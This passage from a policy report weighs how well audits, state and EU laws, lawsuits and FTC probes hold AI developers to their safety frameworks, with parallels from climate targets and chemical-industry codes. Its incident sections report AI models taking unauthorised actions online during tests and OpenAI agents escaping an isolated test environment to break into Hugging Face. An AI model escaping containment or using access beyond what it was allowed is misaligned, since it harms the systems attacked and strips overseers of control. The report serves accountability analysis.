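Homewood and colleagues name only one other developer, G42, that had committed by May 2025 to compliance reviews of its framework. OpenAI had made a narrower commitment to third-party audits of its security controls, and the paper lists no comparable promise from Google DeepMind. The Seoul commitments mention reviews of internal accountability and governance but don't guarantee a public finding on each obligation.

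Outside specialists have also reviewed Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons risks. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a post on LessWrong, reports that SecureBio reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports using non-public data. The post assesses Claude Mythos 5.1 using only public evidence. It agrees that the model is probably below Anthropic's higher weapons threshold, but criticizes Anthropic for disclosing no outside check of that finding, which relied heavily on the judgment of perhaps fewer than ten experts.

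Government institutes mostly test models, and they can publish findings that a developer would rather keep private. On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its cybersecurity tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Government institutes don't depend on developers' fees, but they may depend on developers for early access to models.

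The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants to extend this kind of checking to whole companies. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, cofounded it in 2025 and launched it in January 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper from AVERI and its collaborators, argues that auditors should have deep access to non-public information and should examine internal models, information security and how a company makes safety decisions. Testing only a released model would miss all three.

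AVERI proposes four levels of assurance, with higher levels requiring more access. This would help graders, because "independently audited" could otherwise mean either a week of reading policies or months inside the company. But Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes the organization as a think tank, and AVERI launched with an audit framework but no audit results.

AVERI has tried to limit its dependence on AI companies. It accepts free use of their models but no money from them, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, some of it from AI company employees, who Brundage told The Decoder "know where the bodies are buried". Brundage expects insurers and business customers to push developers towards audits even where no law requires them.

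### How breaches came to light

No published compliance audit has so far uncovered any of the disputed cases. The table lists how outsiders learned of each case and what an auditor might have added.

| Case | How it came to light | What an auditor could have added |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's limit on dishonesty | AI Lab Watch compared two public documents | The missing result for xAI's biology and chemistry limit |
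| OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | The Midas Project read OpenAI's safety report | An independent reading of the disputed rule |
| Google's Deep Think evaluations | The Midas Project noticed that Google pointed to an older model's tests | Whether Google ran new tests, and on which model |
| OpenAI's computing pledge | Current and former staff spoke to Fortune | Records of how many chips the team received |
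| OpenAI's missing risk tiers | Outsiders noticed that OpenAI had published none | Whether OpenAI assigned tiers internally |
| Anthropic's missing weapons filters | Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026 | Possibly, discovery months earlier |

Auditors would have done little to help detect xAI's breach. AI Lab Watch found it within about a month, while an annual audit might have taken a year. But in the Google case and the other two OpenAI cases, auditors could use internal records to settle a question that outsiders have been unable to answer.

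An audit might find a lapse like Anthropic's missing filters against biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors chat with the company's models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but vetted many of them too weakly to stop even low-skilled attackers.

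Anthropic later used a model to search the affected conversations and had staff read the most worrying ones, excluding deliberate safety tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse. The company lowered its confidence in its February report, which had not considered these platforms, and raised that report's risk rating from "very low" to "low".

This changes the score for Anthropic's commitment to ASL-3 deployment safeguards, which it had appeared to keep. The policy in force in 2025 let Anthropic replace the usual safeguards for internal use and sufficiently trusted users, but only with a combination of access controls and monitoring. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging, so nobody was monitoring the traffic. A fair score is "kept" for ordinary customers and "broken" for the contractor platforms, where the breach was apparently a mistake.

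An ordinary audit could easily have missed this. A sample of logged conversations, however large, would have contained none of the affected traffic. To find the problem, an auditor would have had to list every way of reaching the models and test whether the filters worked on each. METR was reviewing part of the February report during the last weeks of the gap, but its review did not cover the sections on chemical and biological weapons.

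Outsiders prompted two other discoveries. In April 2026, a tip alerted Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. They had access for several weeks, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without its biological filters. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Mowshowitz notes that the company discovered these incidents only in a large review it began after OpenAI's troubles.

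Anthropic planned to have METR independently review the July incidents and the one the UK institute reported. In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked the company to commit to releasing METR's findings in full and to give a date. A promise to commission a review is much weaker without a date and a commitment to release the full findings.

### Whether verified promises fare better

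Nobody can yet calculate whether developers keep audited promises more often than unaudited ones. That would require published findings on a reasonable number of audited promises and a comparable set of unaudited ones. METR's reviews don't provide these data, because they mostly assess arguments about risk and all those described here concern one company. They do show that outsiders with access find errors that the public could not, such as the missing survey answer.

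A developer can pass even a thorough audit if its rules are weak. Suppose a framework requires only that executives "consider" outside advice before a release. An auditor who finds an email showing that they considered it can record full compliance, even if they then rejected the advice. Anthropic's promises to delay depend on strong evidence about its competitors, so an auditor would probably find that the promises had not applied. A grader should therefore read the obligations before giving a developer any credit for passing an audit.

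Reviewers may also be lenient with a company they hope to work with again. Fees are one reason, but access can matter as much to a research group that needs early models. METR criticised Anthropic publicly while Anthropic held a veto, which is somewhat reassuring, but outsiders can't know about reviews that a developer suppressed or objections that a reviewer decided not to press.

Developers also have legitimate reasons to limit access. Homewood and colleagues describe an insider at Amazon Web Services who identified a weakness during a security compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's customer data. Model weights would be an even more attractive target. Companies can reduce this risk by tracking which files reviewers open and keeping the most sensitive documents in a secure room, but these precautions make the audit slower and more expensive.

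Anthropic tried a cheaper method in August 2026. It gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to look for omissions in the draft risk report. After 24 minutes the model produced a review that called one section too reassuring and objected to the complete redaction of an important incident. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. The model had access to material that few outside reviewers see, but its review can't count as external verification, because Anthropic built the model, chose its instructions and decided what to publish.

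### Who invites an audit

A developer's willingness to be audited can help a grader forecast compliance, even if audits do nothing to improve conduct, because a developer that expects to pass has more reason to invite an auditor than one that expects to fail.

Suppose half of all developers are reliable and keep 80% of their promises, while the other half are unreliable and keep 40%. Reliable developers invite an audit 60% of the time and unreliable ones 20%. Assume the audits don't change anyone's behaviour.

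| Group | Share who are reliable | Promises kept |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that invite an audit | 75% | 70% |
| Developers that do not | 33% | 53% |
| All developers | 50% | 60% |

If developers keep 60% of their safety promises, and an invited audit is present for 47% of kept promises and 30% of broken ones, the likelihood ratio is about 1.6. A grader who knows only that a developer invited an audit should then raise the forecast from 60% to 70%. Requiring every developer to undergo an audit would not by itself raise the 60% rate, and the presence of an audit would no longer help to distinguish one developer from another. Compulsory audits are worthwhile only if they change conduct or the auditors publish what they find.

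A developer's invitation to an outside reviewer is informative only if an unreliable developer would be afraid to make it. A developer risks very little if it chooses a friendly reviewer, limits the review to its strongest area and can veto publication, so it might invite such a review no matter how badly it had behaved. The invitation is stronger evidence when the developer commits in advance to publish the findings and someone else chooses or approves the reviewer.

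The timing of an invitation and the size of the developer also affect what the invitation means. Anthropic announced METR's review of the summer incidents after they had become public, when a company has an obvious reason to repair its reputation. A small developer may decline an audit because it can't afford one, since some of the costs are the same for a company of any size. A grader should compare developers with similar resources and give the most credit for invitations made before anything has gone wrong.

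## Legal entrenchment

*Legal entrenchment* is the degree to which law, contract or a company's charter makes a promise enforceable and hard to withdraw. A voluntary promise lasts only as long as the developer wants it to, so a developer that invites an auditor this year can decline to invite one next year. A law can make a promise enforceable but still easy to withdraw, if it penalizes a developer for breaking the promise but lets the developer delete it the day before acting. The first American laws on frontier AI work roughly this way.

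### Five forms of promise

| Form | Who can enforce it | Penalty for a breach | How the developer can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on a website | Nobody | Lost reputation | At will |
| Claim covered by consumer-protection law | The Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and sometimes private plaintiffs | Court orders, surrendered profits, fines per violation | At will, but only for the future |
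| Framework that the law requires the developer to follow | In California, the attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | At will, with a published justification |
| Duty fixed by statute | The authority named in the statute | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to 3% of worldwide revenue in the EU | Only by persuading lawmakers |
| Term of a settlement or charter | The other party to a settlement; directors or shareholders for a charter | Usually a court order to comply | Only with the consent of the other party, or of enough shareholders |

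Promises lower in the table are harder to withdraw, but they do not always carry larger penalties. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation under the state's consumer-protection law, according to PPC Land (2026). The maximum penalty under California's AI safety law is $1 million per violation, the same as the maximum for 100 violations of the Florida law. If a court counted each of a million misled customers as a violation of the Florida law, the maximum would be $10 billion. A court is unlikely to award that much, but a company's lawyers have to consider the possibility.

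Consumer-protection law punishes deception, but a developer can abandon a promise without deceiving anyone. If a developer says it monitors every test of its models and doesn't, a regulator can act. If it does monitor them and later announces that it will stop, it has probably misled nobody. The law therefore gives more support to claims about what a developer is doing now than to promises about what it will do later.

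Commitments written into settlements and charters can be the hardest to abandon, depending on whose consent the developer needs. OpenAI can't depart from the terms it agreed with California in October 2025 without the attorney general's consent. Anthropic's shareholders, by contrast, can change the arrangements for its Long-Term Benefit Trust with a large enough majority.

### California's SB 53

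SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, or intend to, and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The bill followed a stricter one that the governor vetoed in 2024, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* calls its approach "very light-touch". The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A large developer has to do four things:

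1. Publish a framework. It must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including how it sets danger thresholds, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights. The law leaves the thresholds and safeguards to the developer.
2. Follow the framework. A developer that breaks its own rules also breaks the law.
3. Report. By the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments under the framework, their results and the part that outsiders played. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
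4. Review the framework at least once a year. After a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Each of these violations carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue to recover it.

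Suppose the invented developer's SB 53 framework contains its promise of an outside examination for any model scoring above 60% on a hacking test. If a model scores 65% and the developer skips the examination, it risks the fine. If it first raises the threshold to 80%, it has followed its framework and only has to publish a justification for the change. The statute sets no standard for a good justification and does not clearly require the developer to publish it before acting. The developer could apparently raise the threshold on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and publish its justification on 31 March. In the earlier model's terms, SB 53 raises L but adds little to V.

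The 30-day rule should at least make silent revisions riskier. Zhu found that xAI had changed its framework four times by June 2026 without publishing any account of the changes. If any of those changes was material, came after 1 January and affected the document xAI uses to comply with SB 53, the law required xAI to publish a justification.

Some duties that look fixed also depend on the developer's own definitions. A developer must publish a new report for a modified model only if the modification is substantial, and its framework must describe how it decides that. Google released its updated Deep Think mode six weeks after the law took effect and cited an older model's evaluations. Google's own test for a substantial modification partly determines whether it owed the public a new report, although a court could reject that test.

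The law may do more to help the state detect breaches than to punish them. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Graders outside government will see little of this information, because incident reports and employee reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state must publish annual summaries from January 2027, but they won't identify the companies.

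### New York and the European Union

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. The amended act resembles California's SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer could have broken it by December 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The maximum for each later violation fell from $30 million to $3 million. A developer that repeatedly breaks its framework could still pay more per violation in New York than in California.

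New York will also have a specialised regulator. According to Davis Polk, a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and share enforcement with the state attorney general. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking power as broad. The department might be able to define a term such as "material" without new legislation, although nobody yet knows how it will use this power.

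Federal action could override both state laws before a promise comes due. Eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order telling the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and Gallagher notes that it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. A forecast about a promise due in 2028 should therefore allow for the chance that the law behind it no longer applies.

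The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A developer can show that it complies by signing and following the voluntary Code of Practice, but these duties apply even if it doesn't sign. The code sets a higher standard for the content of a safety framework than SB 53 does. Signatories must adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the code defines as one that "goes beyond best practice" (quoted in METR 2025). A framework with little substance could fail that test, although someone has to decide what counts as state of the art.

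The European Commission can fine a developer of these models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At OpenAI's current revenue, 3% would be about $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum fine for one violation. The Commission gained this power only in August 2026, so there is little enforcement to judge yet.

European regulators may also see promises that the public can't. OpenAI calls its *Frontier Governance Framework* the "publicly available summary" of its framework for the European code. An outside grader reading the summary could therefore underestimate what OpenAI has committed to do in Europe.

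### The two-document pattern

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and the risks of sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its "voluntary safety policy" and describe what it considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law. Gallagher mainly criticizes the compliance framework for defining tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them.

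In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 ensures that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" as models improve or competition intensifies. About two months later, it openly dropped its pause commitment. Doing so openly was consistent with the announcement, but the commitment was in the voluntary policy, and the law gave nobody a way to object. Outsiders had probably paid more attention to the pause commitment than to anything in the compliance document.

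OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect, and designated it as the framework the law requires. In February, the Midas Project had alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its older Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI denied the allegation (Fortune, 2026). A similar allegation might be harder to make now, because OpenAI could argue that violating the Preparedness Framework alone no longer breaks the law. But OpenAI says that the two documents together describe its practices, so a regulator might not accept that argument.

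In the new framework, OpenAI makes one fairly firm promise, not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. However, OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and much of the rest of the framework is tentative. The company uses its tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable". It calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and says most of its tiers for loss of control may change substantially. The framework applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally and, "in some cases", to models it uses internally.

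Keeping two documents can be reasonable. A voluntary policy lets a developer try an ambitious safeguard that might prove unworkable, which its lawyers would resist putting in a document it can be fined for breaching. OpenAI also points out that its Preparedness Framework can cover dangers that do not fit the legal definitions. But this leaves the most demanding promises with the least legal protection, and a reader who hears that the law now requires developers to follow their safety frameworks could easily assume the opposite.

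### The missing risk tiers

OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, all without publishing the risk tiers described in its new framework. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI violated SB 53 at least three times in 2026. OpenAI says it complies. It told Fortune that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and that the newer framework explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

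The allegation has some merit whether or not OpenAI assigned tiers privately. SB 53 required OpenAI to summarise the results of the assessments made under its framework, and any tier it assigned looks like one of those results. If it assigned none, it may have failed to follow the framework. OpenAI could argue in the first case that its published results under the Preparedness Framework were an adequate summary, and in the second that assigning a tier was not "practicable" in a category it still calls exploratory.

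Those answers work better for cyberattacks than for loss of control. OpenAI published an assessment of Astra's cyberattack risk and gave the model its highest rating, so readers learned the substance even without a tier. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent assessment for loss of control. That is the most serious gap, since OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment only weeks before Astra's release.

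There is no public record of a penalty or a ruling on the dispute. If a court found one violation per release, the maximum fine would be $3 million, about half an hour of OpenAI's revenue. The score stays "undisclosed" for now, but the case shows that a legal duty may lead to a dispute quickly. OpenAI had written these rules itself less than five weeks before the first of the three releases.

### The attack on Hugging Face

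In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment that was meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI said its system had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

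SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites Politico's finding that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. Most kinds involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining kind involves a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law's rules on release reports didn't apply either, because OpenAI had not released the models.

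In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, a law it had once opposed, to models in training and testing. It was the first major developer to request changes to the law. The request is some evidence that OpenAI was willing to accept a stricter duty, but it is a weak signal because the new rule would also bind OpenAI's rivals, and OpenAI proposed it after an attack that had already made tighter regulation likely.

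### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls on 16 November.

The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition law (section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code), which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the state's Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53. The unfair competition law can also help enforce more specialised statutes. LawAI expects the state to use it to enforce a law on AI training data that has no enforcement provision of its own.

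California makes several allegations, none of which a court has yet decided:

- OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.
- It failed to comply with its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.
- It has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
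- It obstructed the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

The state wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works, impose civil penalties and make it give up profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

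The unfair competition claim is more relevant than the nuisance claim to whether a developer keeps its commitments, because it depends partly on whether OpenAI's conduct matched its assurances. The nuisance claim concerns danger to the public, so California could win it even if OpenAI had never promised anything. A grader who reads only the verdict could therefore mistake a ruling about dangerous testing for a ruling about a broken promise.

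The allegation about internal policies could matter beyond this case. People normally can't sue a company just for ignoring an internal rule, but a company may have misled the public if it claimed to have strong controls while ignoring its own rules. If the court accepts that reasoning, developers will have more reason to follow even their unpublished policies, but also a reason to write fewer of them.

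Private groups are suing under the same law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits filed *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems, and they ask for court orders. Private plaintiffs under this law generally have to show that they lost money or property, but the attorney general does not. The suit also relies much more on the general danger of AI than on particular broken promises, so even a victory might reveal little about whether the companies keep their commitments.

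### The Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. On 14 October 2026 it sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency requested documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies in subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

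Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). A spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

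The FTC is investigating both companies but has not publicly accused either of breaking the law. A grader shouldn't lower a developer's score just for receiving a subpoena, particularly as the agency plans to send more. Politics may also affect which companies the agency investigates. Anthropic had warned investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny.

The FTC often settles cases through a consent order, in which the company agrees to specific duties, and it can seek fines if the company later violates the order. An investigation into an ordinary claim on a developer's website could therefore lead to a settlement term that the developer can't withdraw alone.

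### Whether developers promise less

Legal penalties should make developers more likely to keep the promises they put into a binding document, but they also give developers a reason to put less into it. The combined effect depends on what happens to the promises left out.

Suppose a developer would keep 60% of its 20 voluntary promises. A new law then requires a binding framework, and the developer puts eight of the promises into it. Because it could now be fined for breaking those eight, it would keep 90% of them.

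| What happens to the other 12 promises | Binding promises kept | Voluntary promises kept | Total kept | Share of remaining promises kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law, so all 20 stay voluntary | None | 12 | 12 | 60% |
| They stay in a voluntary policy | 7.2 | 7.2 | 14.4 | 72% |
| They stay, but the developer now keeps only 40% | 7.2 | 4.8 | 12 | 60% |
| The developer drops them | 7.2 | None | 7.2 | 90% |

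The developer has the highest compliance rate in the last row, even though it keeps the fewest promises there. A regulator that judged the law by compliance rate alone would consider that outcome a success. Graders can avoid this mistake by recording the share of promises the developer kept, how many it made before the law, and what those promises required.

The first year offers some evidence of both effects. The OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano before the deadline in its settlement terms, which is the clearest case of a developer meeting a legally binding commitment on time, although making an appointment is a small burden compared with delaying a model. The evidence from SB 53 is weaker, because the allegations against OpenAI have produced no public penalty and nobody has shown that the law changed a release decision.

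Some evidence suggests that law encourages developers to promise less, but it is incomplete. Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote separate compliance documents, and Anthropic's is less demanding than its voluntary policy. But neither company had a binding framework before SB 53, so there is no earlier version to compare. Developers were also weakening their voluntary policies before the law took effect, so fines cannot explain those changes. Anthropic attributed the end of its pause commitment to competition, uncertain evidence and the political climate.

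A forecaster should first establish which document contains the promise. The forecast should be somewhat higher for a specific duty in a binding framework than for the same words in a voluntary policy. The difference should be small while the maximum fine is $1 million, and larger where the European Commission can enforce the duty. If the binding framework only says that the developer will act "as appropriate", the developer will probably comply, but outsiders will learn almost nothing about its conduct from that compliance.

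### Minimum standards

Critics of SB 53 want the law to set minimum standards for the contents of a framework. Gallagher identifies three gaps: weak or missing minimum standards, no independent check on compliance, and no barrier to weakening a commitment when it becomes inconvenient. An auditor could check compliance, but would be of little use while the minimum standards were weak or missing.

In Gallagher's summary, the AI policy analyst Dean Ball argues that it is arguably a strength that SB 53 does not prescribe standards, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to identify the best ones, and technologists should lead instead. Anthropic's experience gives this argument some support. The company reworded its threshold for automated AI research four times in about sixteen months. If lawmakers had copied the first version into a statute, they would have locked in wording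 that the company soon found unclear.

Gallagher accepts that policymakers probably should not write the technical standards, but objects to leaving that to the companies that have to meet them. She points instead to accounting in the United States, where a nonprofit board with technical expertise writes the rules and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a related system for AI, in which the government would set the outcomes it wants and license private bodies to compete to develop ways of achieving them. No such institution exists yet, and bodies that compete for developers' business might also compete to be lenient unless the government supervised them closely.

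Some minimum standards would avoid Ball's objection because lawmakers could set them without making technical judgements about danger, such as choosing the right score on a hacking test. Lawmakers could require a stated safeguard for every threshold in a framework. They could also require 60 days' public notice before a developer weakens a commitment. The hypothetical developer that raised its threshold from 60% to 80% on 1 March would then have to wait until 30 April to use the new threshold, or have the outside examination done. This would make promises harder to revise, which SB 53 barely does. Deciding which changes count as weakening would be difficult, since developers often tighten one part of a commitment while loosening another.

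## What predicts follow-through in other industries

AI developers' record is too short to show whether a rule such as 60 days' notice would lead them to keep more promises. Suppose developers kept 80% of promises under one rule and 60% under another. It would take about 80 promises under each rule to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. AI developers have made perhaps a few dozen promises that have come due, many of them from the same few companies. Companies in other industries have made thousands, and researchers have checked whether some of them were kept.

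### Missed and vanished climate targets

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets due in 2020. The companies had reported these targets to CDP, which collects environmental data from businesses. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of emissions from either the company's own operations or the energy it bought.

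The study found that 633 companies (61%) reported achieving their targets, 88 (8%) reported missing them, and 320 (31%) stopped reporting on them without having achieved them. When 2020 arrived, for example, Finnair's financial statements did not mention its target for that year and set new ones for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). An AI developer's commitment dropped in this way counts as "undisclosed" or "revised away".

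Jiang and colleagues compared the dropped targets that limited total emissions with the companies' actual emissions in 2020. The companies would have missed about 63% of these targets, though some may have dropped a target to adopt a more ambitious one. The pandemic explains little of the dropping, since only 15% of the companies that dropped targets did so in 2020.

The success rate therefore depends heavily on how a grader treats the vanished targets. Leaving them out gives 88%, and counting them all as failures gives 61%. If 37% of them would have succeeded, as the emissions data suggest, the rate is about 72%. All three figures rely on companies' self-reported data, and the sample excludes companies that stopped reporting to CDP altogether.

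Three of the study's findings bear on forecasting:

- **Ambition.** Companies with more ambitious targets were no more likely to fail.
- **Early progress.** Companies that later failed or dropped their targets were more likely to have been behind schedule years earlier.
- **Industry.** Companies in high-emission industries, where cuts are harder, achieved fewer targets. In the energy sector only two companies openly failed, but about 39% of targets disappeared.

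The results for disclosure laws are less intuitive. Targets disappeared at 34% of companies in countries that require environmental disclosure, compared with 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it. They also allow that companies elsewhere may report their results less accurately. The first explanation matches the earlier model of a developer's choices, in which a greater penalty for breaking a promise leads the developer to revise it if the penalty for revising remains small.

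Companies faced few consequences for missing their targets. Only three of the 88 open failures received any media coverage, and all three companies had already admitted the failure in their own reports. Across the whole group, the study found no significant effect of failure on share prices, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals. But ratings and media sentiment had improved when companies first announced their targets, so companies could get most of the benefit of a promise just by making it.

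### Codes, certificates and inspections

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a closer parallel to AI safety frameworks because its members promised to manage risks and chose their own goals. The industry's American trade association launched it after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The programme had more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies graded their own progress, and a board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

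King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using emissions data from 3,606 plants. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. Companies with higher emissions than their peers were more likely to be members. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and in some analyses more slowly. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

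This evidence is about whether the programme changed conduct, which is slightly different from whether members kept their promises. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper, so a member could have followed the codes without reducing its emissions.

The programme may have had more effect on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, and *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) lists it among the studies that found self-regulation improved performance. Accidents can shut a plant, so companies had their own reasons to prevent them.

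From 2005 the association required outside auditors to certify every member. Researchers tested whether certification helped by comparing members before and after the change with non-members over the same period. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

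The auditors' task probably explains much of this. They certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but didn't require any particular level of emissions, according to a draft of the emissions study (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). By 2002, according to the same draft, laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so certification may have had little left to add.

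Voluntary certification has a somewhat better record. ISO 14001 is a voluntary international standard for environmental management, and Responsible Care modelled its certification on it. In the 2013 draft, Vidovic and colleagues describe two studies of ISO 14001 as the most systematic. Both found that certified facilities reduced pollution more than uncertified ones. This may be because better-run companies are more likely to volunteer, just as reliable AI developers may be more likely to invite an audit. But both studies tried to compare similar facilities, so that may not explain the whole difference.

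Certified companies also differ in how seriously they take a standard. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) found that compliance among certified companies in China depended on factors such as how closely customers monitored them and whether the companies expected customers to punish violations.

Government inspections seem to have a similar effect. Under a US Environmental Protection Agency policy, companies that find, report and correct their own violations can receive lower penalties. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) used data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act to see which ones followed through after committing to police themselves. Facilities followed through more often when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Those with poor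 compliance histories were significantly less likely to do so.

Short and Toffel also found better follow-through among facilities that had committed themselves without an explicit threat of penalties. A grader might therefore give less credit to a promise that an AI developer makes while under investigation. However, regulators may threaten the facilities they trust least, in which case the threats would not have caused the poor follow-through.

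### Cage-free egg pledges

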